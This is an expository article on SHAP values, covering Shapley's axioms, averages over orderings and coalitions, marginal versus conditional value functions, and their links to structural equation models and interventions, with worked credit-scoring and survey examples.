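# SHAP values as an average over orderings of the inputs and over structural equation models

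## Crediting a prediction to the inputs that produced it

A SHAP value is the amount of a machine-learning model's prediction that is credited to one of its inputs. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and the method uses his 1953 rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To compute the value for one input, an analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes when that input is revealed, and averages this change over every possible order of the inputs.

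If the analyst fills in the unknown inputs from their correlation with the known ones, the SHAP average over orderings of the inputs is also an average over causal models. Each ordering then corresponds to one structural equation model, which is a set of equations describing what causes what. Researchers disagree about how much one can learn about causes from this average.

### A loan score and its baseline

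Suppose a bank has a trained model that turns three facts about an applicant into a credit score. Such a model is a prediction function: values go in, a number comes out. The values are its inputs, or "features" in much of the literature. This one is simple enough to write down, with income and debt in thousands of dollars and age in years:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × age

The bank's applicants have an average income of 50, an average debt of 20 and an average age of 40, so the average score is 580. This average is the baseline, the best guess for an applicant the bank knows nothing about. One applicant has an income of 70, a debt of 30 and an age of 45, and scores 595. How much of the extra 15 points comes from each of income, debt and age?

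An additive attribution assigns one number to each input so that the baseline plus all the numbers equals the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its account of SHAP on this form. The requirement that the numbers add up is weak, because giving income all 15 points would satisfy it, and so would giving each input 5.

For this formula there is an obvious choice, which is to multiply each coefficient by the input's distance from its average:

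| Input | Applicant | Average | Distance | Coefficient | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70 | 50 | +20 | 2 | +40 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 | +10 | −3 | −30 |
| Age | 45 | 40 | +5 | 1 | +5 |

The credits sum to 15. (Lundberg and Lee's printed version of the rule gives the intercept, here 500, as the starting point. That would make the total 515, so the starting point has to be the average prediction.)

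The rule gives an obvious answer in this example only because two conditions both hold. The formula is a sum, so 20 extra units of income add 40 points whatever the debt is. The table also relies on the unstated assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated, so knowing someone's income gives no information about their debt.

### Where the obvious answer runs out

When a function is not a sum of separate terms for each input, the credit an input gets can depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the example of a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. Both inputs are 1 in this case. Before either is revealed, with all four combinations equally likely, the expected output is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide between the inputs. Revealing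 the first input raises the expected output to 1, so it gets the full 1/4 and the second input gets nothing. If the second input is revealed first, it gets the full 1/4 instead.

Earlier explanation methods hid one input at a time. The output stayed at 1 each time, so those methods gave both inputs zero credit and left the quarter unexplained. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method gives each input an eighth, which seems right because the inputs have identical roles.

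Correlation causes the same problem even when the formula is a plain sum. In a version of the bank example without age, people who earn more also tend to borrow more. Incomes and debts are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, so someone whose income is 20 above average will, on a best guess, have a debt 10 above average, and someone whose debt is 10 above average will have an income 5 above average. The applicant's income and debt together are worth 40 − 30 = 10 points.

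| What the bank learns first | Credit to income | Credit to debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Debt | +30 | −20 | +10 |

If income comes first, the expected score rises by 40 for the income and falls by 30 for the debt that usually accompanies it. The actual debt then matches what the bank expected, so it changes nothing. If debt comes first, the expected score falls by 30 for the debt and rises by 10 for the 5 units of extra income that usually come with such a debt. Income then turns out 15 units higher than expected, which adds 30.

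The debt therefore lowers this applicant's score by 0 points, 20 points, or the 30 in the earlier table, even though the applicant and the formula haven't changed. An analyst who ignores a known income when guessing the debt gets 30 again. This method gives marginal SHAP values, while using the correlation between income and debt gives conditional ones. An analyst who uses the correlation has to decide how to handle the order of the inputs.

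One way to choose the order of the inputs is to ask which causes which. If people borrow more because they earn more, it seems fair to credit income with the effect of the debt that usually comes with it. If debt drives people to find better-paid work, crediting income this way seems odd. Stating these two possibilities precisely requires a structural equation model.

### Equations with a direction

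A structural equation model, or SEM, has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. In a linear SEM every equation is a weighted sum. Here is one for the bank, with each quantity measured from its average:

income ← u₁
debt ← 0.5 × income + u₂
score ← 2 × income − 3 × debt

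The errors u₁ and u₂ are independent, so income and debt have no hidden common cause. The score has no error term because the model computes it exactly.

The equations use arrows instead of equals signs because each line is an assignment. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, treats the right-hand side as determining the left, so the equation can't be rearranged to reverse cause and effect. In this SEM, a rise in income raises debt, but a rise in debt doesn't change income. The numbers 0.5, 2 and −3 are path coefficients. Each gives the change in the left-hand variable when one cause increases by a unit and everything else is held fixed. The technique goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 worked out how to read correlations off a diagram of such arrows.

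Income affects the score both directly and through debt. The direct effect is the path coefficient, 2, and the indirect effect is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) uses the standard definition of the total effect as the sum of the two, which is 0.5 in this example. With more variables, the total effect is still the sum, over all directed paths, of the product of the coefficients along each path.

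At 0.5 points per unit, an income 20 units above average contributes 10 points. This matches the credit for income in the table above when the bank learned it first.

### Observing a value and setting it

A total effect describes what happens when somebody changes a variable from outside, rather than just learning its value. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) illustrates the difference with invented data on 1,500 prisoners, 500 of whom volunteered for a rehabilitation programme. Within two years, police had rearrested 20% of the volunteers and 50% of the rest. These figures help predict whether a given prisoner will be rearrested, but they don't give the rearrest rate under a compulsory programme, because the volunteers may have been more motivated to begin with.

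Setting a variable X to a value x is called an intervention and is written do(X = x). In a structural equation model, an intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.

The two operations give different numbers in the bank's SEM. If the bank observes a debt 10 above average, the expected score falls by only 20, because such a debt is a sign of higher income. If the bank instead sets the debt 10 above average, perhaps by handing out loans at random, the expected score falls by the full 30, because debt isn't in the equation for income and so income doesn't change.

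Confusing the two can lead to wrong conclusions even when the arithmetic is correct. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. Blood glucose in their example is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. If a model predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrates, Shapley values that use the correlations give a large breakfast negative credit, as though it protected against the disease.

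Breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example, and changing the breakfast would not change whether the patient has diabetes. But a big breakfast could also explain a high glucose reading, so once the reading is known, learning that the patient ate one makes diabetes less likely. The negative credit given to breakfast is therefore correct as a statement about prediction.

### Opposite arrows, same correlation

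Could the bank find out from its records whether income drives debt or debt drives income? Here is the rival SEM:

debt ← v₂
income ← 0.5 × debt + v₁
score ← 2 × income − 3 × debt

Income and debt are each scaled to have a variance of 1. In the first SEM, the error in income has variance 1 and the error in debt has variance 0.75. In the other SEM, these two values are swapped. Both models give a correlation of 0.5 between income and debt. If the errors are normally distributed, the models also give the same joint distribution, so no amount of data on income and debt can distinguish them.

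The two SEMs predict different effects from interventions. If everyone's income is raised by 20, debts and scores both rise by 10 on average under the first SEM. Under the rival SEM, debts don't change and scores rise by 40. The total effect of income on the score is therefore 0.5 in the first model and 2 in the rival.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, point out that two variables can also move together because of a hidden common cause or a biased way of collecting the sample. More generally, Maathuis and Nandy argue that even perfect knowledge of how the variables are distributed does not yield causal effects without causal assumptions.

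When the errors are not normal, or the relationship is curved, the shape of the data can give some evidence of the true causal direction. Mooij and colleagues tested methods that use such evidence on 100 real pairs of variables with a known direction, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods picked the right direction 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is weak evidence, and a bank would be unwise to rely on it.

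### From game theory to software

In 1953, Shapley wanted to know what a player should expect from a game in which players gain by cooperating. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described his answer as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions in 2010, treating the inputs as players and the change in the prediction as the winnings. They wanted to explain any classifier's predictions in the way that was already possible for a few simple classifiers. Their first example is a Titanic passenger to whom a simple model gives a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. Being female raised the passenger's estimated chance, while travelling third class and being an adult lowered it. By 2014 they had extended the method to models that predict quantities,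 and in an experiment with 122 people the explanations improved participants' understanding of the model.

Lundberg and Lee named the method SHAP in 2017. They showed that six existing explanation techniques shared the additive form, argued that Shapley's rule was the only one of that form with certain desirable properties, and published software.

The method is still in everyday use. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply a version of it to FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94. For the baseline, they chose a bland sentence about a financial statement, which scores −0.04, instead of using an average. The method divides the difference of 0.98 among the parts of the earnings sentence, giving 0.95 to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter".

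*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses SHAP to study memorization in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data and measured how much better it ranked a pair of responses when that pair had been in its training set. They then fitted a small neural network to predict this memorization from features of the pair, and used conditional SHAP values to credit the network's predictions to those features. In a dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, the identity of the chatbot that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors, which suggests that the reward model had partly learned whose style people liked.

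The credits describe the small network, which accounted for only 39% of the variation in memorization on that dataset and 33% on a second one. Verhoeven and colleagues also warn that their results are associations and that finding causes would require intervening on the reward model's internal representations.

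## The average over all orderings of the inputs

A SHAP value depends on the model only through a list of expected predictions, one for each set of inputs whose values the analyst might know. Game theorists call such a set a coalition, because in game theory it is a group of players who work together. The value function v(S) gives the expected prediction when the analyst knows only the inputs in the coalition S, so v(∅), the value for the empty coalition, is the baseline, and v(N), the value for the set N of all n inputs, is the prediction itself.

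When an analyst who knows the inputs in S also learns input i, the expected prediction changes from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), where S ∪ {i} is S with i added. This change is the marginal contribution of i to S.

An ordering determines which coalition comes before each input. If P stands for the inputs ahead of i in some ordering, then i gets a credit of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) in that ordering. The Shapley value φᵢ is the mean of this credit over all orderings, of which there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1:

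φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orderings

In the bank example with correlated inputs, income got +10 when it came first and +30 when debt came first, so its Shapley value is the average, +20. Debt got 0 when income came first and −20 when debt came first, so its Shapley value is −10.

### Six orderings of three inputs

Two inputs have only two orderings, which is too few to show much. Take instead the function

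f = 2x₁ + 4x₂x₃

at the point where all three inputs equal 1, so the prediction is 6. The calculation needs a rule for inputs the analyst doesn't know yet, and the simplest rule sets them to a fixed value, here 0. (Other rules can give very different credits, but the averaging works in the same way.) The value function is then easy to state: v(S) is 2 if S contains x₁, plus 4 if S contains both x₂ and x₃.

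| Ordering | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The credit to x₁ is 2 in every ordering. The product x₂x₃ stays at 0 until the analyst knows both x₂ and x₃, so the full credit of 4 goes to the later of the two. Each comes later in three of the six orderings, so its average credit is 2.

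### Counting coalitions instead of orderings

Some of the calculations in that table are redundant. The credit to x₂ is the same in the ordering x₁, x₃, x₂ as in x₃, x₁, x₂, because the same two inputs come before it and their order doesn't matter. The analyst can therefore compute each marginal contribution once and count how many orderings share it.

Fix an input i and a coalition S that doesn't contain it. For exactly the members of S to come before i, they must fill the first |S| places, where |S| is the number of inputs in S. They can do so in |S|! different orders. The remaining n − |S| − 1 inputs come after i, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the n! orderings gives the weight on S, and so the second form of the Shapley value:

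φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

Herren and Hahn (2022) write this out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* for three inputs and a fixed baseline, the same set-up as here. The change from learning an input's value has weight 1/3 when neither of the other inputs is known, 1/6 in each of the two cases where only one is known, and 1/3 when both are known. For x₂ this gives (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 4) = 2, as before.

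The weight is also the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes an equivalent two-stage lottery that first draws the coalition's size, with every size equally likely, and then draws a coalition of that size.

Since there are many more medium-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones, each medium-sized one gets little weight. With ten inputs, an input's contribution has a weight of 1/10 when no other input is known, but only 1/1,260 when it joins any particular coalition of four others.

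### Why the credits always add up

Every row of the table sums to 6, the difference between the prediction and the baseline. To see why, write out the credits for the ordering x₂, x₃, x₁:

[v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({2,3}) − v({2})] + [v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3})]

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to v({1,2,3}) − v(∅). The same cancellation happens for any ordering and any number of inputs, so the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅). Game theorists call this property efficiency.

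The proof doesn't depend on the orderings having equal weights. If every row has the same total, any weighted average of the rows has that total too, provided the weights sum to 1. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives the proof in this general form. If the bank put three-quarters of the weight on learning income first, for example, income would get 15 and debt −5, and the total would still be 10. Efficiency is therefore not a reason to prefer SHAP's equal weights to other weights that sum to 1.

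Efficiency does rule out some other kinds of average. The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, gives equal weight to every coalition instead of every ordering. For the function 6x₁x₂x₃, again with absent inputs set to 0, an input contributes 6 if the other two are known and nothing otherwise. This happens in one coalition out of four, so each input's Banzhaf value is 1.5, and the three values sum to 4.5 instead of 6. Each input comes last in a third of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 2, and the three values sum to 6. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, proved more generally that a rule that gives each player a probability-weighted average of its marginal contributions satisfies efficiency only if it is an average over orderings.

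### The axioms and where the equal weights come from

Shapley's rule satisfies three axioms besides efficiency. Symmetry requires equal credit for two inputs that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The null player axiom requires zero credit for an input that never changes the expected prediction. Additivity requires that when a value function is the sum of two others, each input's credit is the sum of its credits under those two.

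A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Additivity and the matching rule for multiplying by a constant let an analyst explain the forest by explaining each tree separately and averaging the explanations.

Simple alternatives to Shapley's rule can break these conditions in ways that look unfair. Gevaert and Saeys imagine three players who produce 1, 2 and 4 on their own. The second and third produce 7 together, and the first adds exactly 1 to any coalition. One alternative values each player at the average output of the coalitions they belong to, which gives 4.25, 5 and 6. These add up to 15.25, although the three players together produce only 8. If the second player then adds 3 more to every coalition they join, the first player's value rises from 4.25 to 5.75, although the first player's contribution hasn't changed. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and the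 first player's stays at 1 however productive the second becomes.

Averages over orderings satisfy additivity and the null player axiom whatever the weights are. The equal weights come from symmetry. To see how, take the function x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and absent inputs set to 0. Whichever input comes second gets a credit of 1. If the orderings with x₁ first have a total weight of p, then x₂ gets p and x₁ gets 1 − p. The two inputs have identical roles, so symmetry requires p = 1/2. (With four or more inputs, some unequal weightings happen to give the same values as equal ones, but any weighting that satisfies symmetry gives Shapley's values.)

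Symmetry without efficiency is not enough to single out the average over all orderings. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that if a rule averages marginal contributions, symmetry requires only that the weight on a coalition depend on its size. The Banzhaf value also meets that condition.

Weber's theorem, as stated in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), shows that without symmetry, the other three axioms and monotonicity together single out the weighted averages over orderings. Monotonicity means that if adding an input never lowers the value function, that input gets no negative credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige), which uses unequal weights to bring in causal knowledge, omits this condition and states that the three axioms are enough. Without monotonicity,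 the weights could be 1.5 on one ordering and −0.5 on the other. These weights sum to 1 and satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but in the example of x₁x₂ they give one input 1.5 and the other −0.5, even though neither ever lowers the output.

### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Gevaert and Saeys prove this by starting with the simplest possible games and building up from them.

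Suppose a value function equals some number c once every input in a group R is known, and 0 until then. The inputs outside R never change its value, so the null player axiom gives them zero credit. The inputs inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credit. The credits sum to c by efficiency, so each input in R gets c divided by the size of R.

After subtracting the baseline, the analyst can write any value function in exactly one way as a sum of such pieces, with one piece for each group of inputs. By additivity, an input's credit is the sum of its shares in the pieces. The axioms therefore determine every input's credit, so at most one rule can satisfy all four. Shapley's rule does satisfy them, so it is the only one.

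The economist John Harsanyi called the sizes of the pieces dividends. A single input's dividend is what it adds on its own, a pair's dividend is what the two add together beyond their separate amounts, and so on for larger groups. In the function 2x₁ + 4x₂x₃, the dividend is 2 for x₁ and 4 for the pair x₂ and x₃, which split it equally and get 2 each. Dehez notes that Shapley derived his formula from this equal split.

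Dividends can also be negative. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example of a function that returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1, each input raises the expected output by 1/4 on its own, and the two together also raise it by 1/4. The pair's dividend is therefore 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Each input gets its own 1/4 plus half of the pair's dividend, for a total of 1/8, which matches the result of their method.

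*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the Shapley value is still the only answer if the axioms apply just to the subgames of a single game and to sums and differences of those subgames. A bank with one model therefore doesn't need to consider how a rule treats every other conceivable value function. In the bank's case, a subgame is what remains of the value function when some of the inputs stay unknown permanently.

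### Interactions disappear in the average

The plain sum g = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ has the same Shapley values as the worked example f at the same point. Each input contributes 2 to g in every ordering, so the values are (2, 2, 2). The function 6x₁x₂x₃ also has these values there.

Setting x₂ to 0 lowers g by 2, f by 4, and the triple product from 6 to 0. These differences can't be determined from the Shapley values alone. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as x₂ and x₃ do in f. Splitting their joint effect equally makes it look like two separate effects.

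The individual orderings still contain some of this information. In the table for f, the credit to x₂ is either 0 or 4, depending on the ordering, whereas for g it would always be 2. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) use this difference in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*. They work with Break Down, an earlier method that reveals the inputs in one chosen order and reports the change at each step. They prove that a SHAP value is the mean of the Break Down contributions over all orderings. The proof starts from the coalition formula and expands each weight into the orderings it counts.

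The example is a two-year-old boy who travelled second class on the Titanic. A random forest gives him a 96.4% chance of survival. The table shows two Break Down explanations of this prediction and the SHAP values, all in percentage points.

| Method | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |
| SHAP | −9 | +24 | +41 |

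If the analyst reveals the boy's class after his sex but before his age, second class slightly lowers his predicted chance, because most second-class passengers were adults. If his age comes first, second class raises his chance by 48 points, because the model predicts a much higher chance for small boys in second class than for small boys in general. The SHAP value of +24 summarizes these cases reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the sign can change. Gosiewska and Biecek prefer to report age and class as a pair, which together add 53.5 points. They also suggest drawing random orderings and showing the spread of the credits beside their average, which would immediately distinguish f from g.

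To measure how common the problem is, Gosiewska and Biecek searched for interactions in 5,600 explanations, covering 50 cases from each of 28 data sets and four models per data set. They report interactions in about 71% of the explanations, but the counts in their tables give about 36% overall, with about half for random forests and one in seven for models built from trees that each use a single input. The models built from single-input trees should have no interactions, and Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the ones their method found to correlations in the data. Even at 36%, many explanations leave out something the model does because they give only one number per input.

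### Fairness among players and explanations for people

The usual argument for equal weights is that they are fair. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) starts from a company that divides its profit among its employees, then applies each axiom to explanations. Employees who contribute equally should earn equally, so a fair explanation should treat every input alike. Someone who contributes nothing should get nothing, as should an input the model doesn't use. The company should pay out the whole profit, and the explanation should account for the whole prediction. If these requirements are right, the theorem allows only one division.

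Shapley started from a player's expected gain, not from fairness. Dehez argues that requiring efficiency and symmetry made the result more of a standard for how to divide things.

It is much less clear that an explanation should meet that standard. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that treating a prediction as a game introduces mathematical properties people may not want in an explanation, and that the game's solution doesn't suit the uses its supporters propose. The product 4x₂x₃ shows the difficulty. If two workers earn 4 together and nothing separately, their employer has to split the money, and 2 each is hard to fault. An analyst doesn't have to split anything and can simply report that the two inputs add 4 together and nothing separately. That explanation is complete, and it is more accurate than assigning 2 to each input.

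Symmetry can be a bad rule even for dividing rewards. Lee and colleagues describe a "copier attack", in which someone copies another person's contribution and both receive equal credit under symmetry. A data set can also contain copies. If a bank records income in both pounds and pence, and the analyst uses the correlation between the two columns, either column is as informative as both. Under symmetry, the columns then share the credit equally, so each looks less important than income would if the bank had recorded it once.

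Herren and Hahn describe a 2020 reply to some of these criticisms by Chen and colleagues, who see nothing wrong with the general approach and leave users to work out which variety of Shapley value suits their problem. That is sensible, but the axioms give users little help with the choice. *The Explanation Game* (2019) makes this complaint about the existing methods, whose developers use the axioms to justify the division but say little about why they set up the game as they do. The uniqueness theorem applies only after a value function has been chosen, so two analysts who fill in the missing inputs differently can both satisfy every axiom and still explain the same prediction differently.

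## What it means for an input to be missing

The bank's model can't score an applicant without an income, a debt and an age, so the model alone doesn't determine the value function v(S). An analyst has to construct it by filling in the unknown inputs, running the model on each completed set of inputs and averaging the results. Much of the disagreement about SHAP values is about where the filled-in numbers should come from.

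### Two averages over the same table

Write x_S for the known values of the case to be explained, and X_R for the remaining inputs, which vary as they do in the data. The two usual value functions are:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws the unknown inputs from their marginal distribution, regardless of the known values. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known values. The word "marginal" here is unrelated to marginal contributions.

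Suppose a travel survey covers four people. A model predicts each person's weekly car trips as their age divided by 10, plus 8 if they hold a driving licence.

| Person | Age | Licence | Predicted trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | No | 1 |
| Ben | 10 | No | 1 |
| Cara | 40 | No | 4 |
| Dev | 40 | Yes | 12 |

The baseline is 4.5 trips, so the SHAP values for Dev's age and licence must add up to 7.5 trips. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the two methods by marking which rows of a small table each one uses. The conditional method keeps only the people who match Dev on the known input, while the marginal method keeps everybody and replaces their values for that input with Dev's. The next table shows the predictions that go into each average, with a dash for each row left out.

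| Person | Licence known, conditional | Licence known, marginal | Age known, conditional | Age known, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 9 | – | 4 |
| Ben | – | 9 | – | 4 |
| Cara | – | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 12 | 10.5 | 8 | 6 |

Averaged over the two orderings, the marginal method attributes 1.5 trips to Dev's age and 6 to his licence, while the conditional method attributes 1.75 and 5.75. The methods differ more within each ordering. If the licence comes first, conditional SHAP attributes all 7.5 trips to it, because the only licence holder in the survey is 40 and Dev's age then adds no information. Marginal SHAP attributes 6 trips to the licence in either order.

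The two methods agree when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but assumed independence to make the calculation practical. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, therefore computes marginal values. Researchers have since argued about whether this shortcut was a mistake or an improvement.

### Linear models

For a linear model, marginal SHAP has a simple formula. Let f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μⱼ be the average of input j. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each known input contributes its actual value and each unknown input its average:

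v(S) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ βⱼμⱼ (over j not in S)

When the analyst learns input i, the term βᵢμᵢ becomes βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The right-hand side does not contain the coalition S, so input i gets the same credit in every ordering, and that credit is also the average over orderings. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the formula for independent inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that marginal SHAP gives the same result when the inputs are correlated. This formula gave the bank's applicant +40 for income and −30 for debt.

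Under the formula, two inputs with equal coefficients and equal values can get different credits if one is further from its average. Sundararajan and Najmi objected in 2019 that this breaks symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that it makes sense because an input at its average does not move the prediction away from the baseline.

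Conditional SHAP is less tidy even for two inputs. If both have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, Rozenfeld gives the credit to the first as

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The second input's credit is β₂x₂ minus the same correction, so correlation moves credit from one input to the other without changing the total. The bank's incomes and debts have the same spread, so the formula also works for them when each is measured from its average. The correction is 0.25 × (−3 × 20 − 2 × 10) = −20. Adding it to +40 and subtracting it from −30 gives the +20 and −10 found earlier.

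### Credit for an input the model never uses

Suppose the bank removes income from its formula and scores people on debt alone, at −3 points per unit. The applicant's debt is 10 units above average, which now lowers the score by 30 points. Marginal SHAP attributes all −30 points to debt. Conditional SHAP attributes −15 to debt and −15 to income, even though the model no longer contains income.

Janzing and colleagues make the point with an even simpler function, f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 1/2. Learning x₂ first also reveals x₁ and raises the expected prediction by 1/2, while learning it second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orderings gives x₂ a conditional SHAP value of 1/4, the same as x₁.

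This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because that axiom applies to the value function, not the model. Learning x₂ changes the expected prediction, so x₂ isn't a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter condition called Dummy, under which an input gets zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal SHAP satisfies this condition and conditional SHAP doesn't.

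Conditional SHAP can give a large share of the credit to an input the model ignores. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) tested a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. Conditional SHAP ranked the second input as more important than the first for over 30% of 500 data points.

How bad this is depends on what the user wants to know. The new scoring formula doesn't use income, and an applicant who thinks it does has misunderstood the formula. But income still carries information about the score, and someone checking whether the bank disadvantages a particular group may want to see that.

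### Ten-year-olds with driving licences

A different problem with the marginal method is that it can evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. To find the expected number of trips for a licence holder, it counted Ana and Ben, who are ten years old, as licence holders. The simple formula returns 9 trips for each of them. A model trained on real survey data would also return a number, but the data would include no ten-year-old licence holders to base it on.

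A second paper by Rozenfeld, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024), shows how much can depend on such answers. In its example, x₁ is normally distributed around 0, and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is x₁ for negative values and 2x₁ for positive ones. An analyst could get these predictions from the formula x₁ + x₁x₂, from a decision tree that splits on x₂ first and then finely on x₁, or from a tree that uses x₁ alone. All three agree on every case that can occur. At x₁ = −2 they give these credits:

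| Model and method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, marginal | −2.70 | +0.30 |
| Tree splitting on x₂ first, marginal | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Tree using x₁ alone, marginal | −2.40 | 0 |
| Any of the three, conditional | −1.80 | −0.60 |

The marginal credit to x₂ changes sign between the first two models, although they give the same output for every real case. Conditional SHAP avoids this, but it gives −0.60 to x₂ even in the tree that doesn't use it. The marginal values correctly describe the three models, which are different programs. However, the programs differ only on impossible inputs, and few users will care about that.

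Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit this weakness, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on realistic records and switched to two invented, irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. Marginal SHAP ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. Conditional SHAP did too, but because the researchers had deliberately correlated the invented columns with race.

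*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) examines how often impossible combinations of inputs come up, by looking for cases where one column of a data set fixes or restricts another. In its loan example, an applicant's age determines a "life stage" column, yet Kernel SHAP tests the model on 35-year-olds whose life stage is "older". It ranks life stage as the main influence on one rejected applicant's prediction. When the researchers rule out impossible pairs, life stage gets zero and age ranks first. In tests on nine data sets, between 64% and 93% of the coalitions broke at least one constraint on average, depending on the data and on which constraints the researchers counted. They found some of the constraints by searching the data, and they acknowledge that searching a small data set can turn up constraints that don't exist.

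### Typing a number into a field

Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal average the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. Their argument is causal, but it concerns only how the model's inputs affect its output.

They start by separating two things that usually have the same value: the applicant's actual income, and the number in the income field of the bank's program. The numbers in the fields cause the score, whatever causes what in the applicant's life. To find out what the income field does, one should therefore set it to 70 and see how the score changes. Typing 70 into that field doesn't alter the debt field, so the other inputs keep the joint distribution they had before. In symbols,

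E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The conditional average would instead describe observing an income of 70, and income would then get credit for effects of the debt field.

An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other. It also explains why software often labels marginal SHAP "interventional", a name that is easy to misread. Raising the number in the income field by 20 adds 40 points to the score. Raising a person's actual income by 20 adds only 10 if higher incomes lead people to borrow more, as in the first structural equation model. Marginal SHAP is based on changes to the field, while causal Shapley values are based on changes to the person's actual income and require a causal model of the applicants.

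Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed, because it treats a correlation between two inputs as if each caused the other. On this view, marginal SHAP has only practical problems, namely sparse data and poor extrapolation. But "practical" seems too mild, because whether an input gets positive or negative credit can depend on how the model behaves in cases that will never arise.

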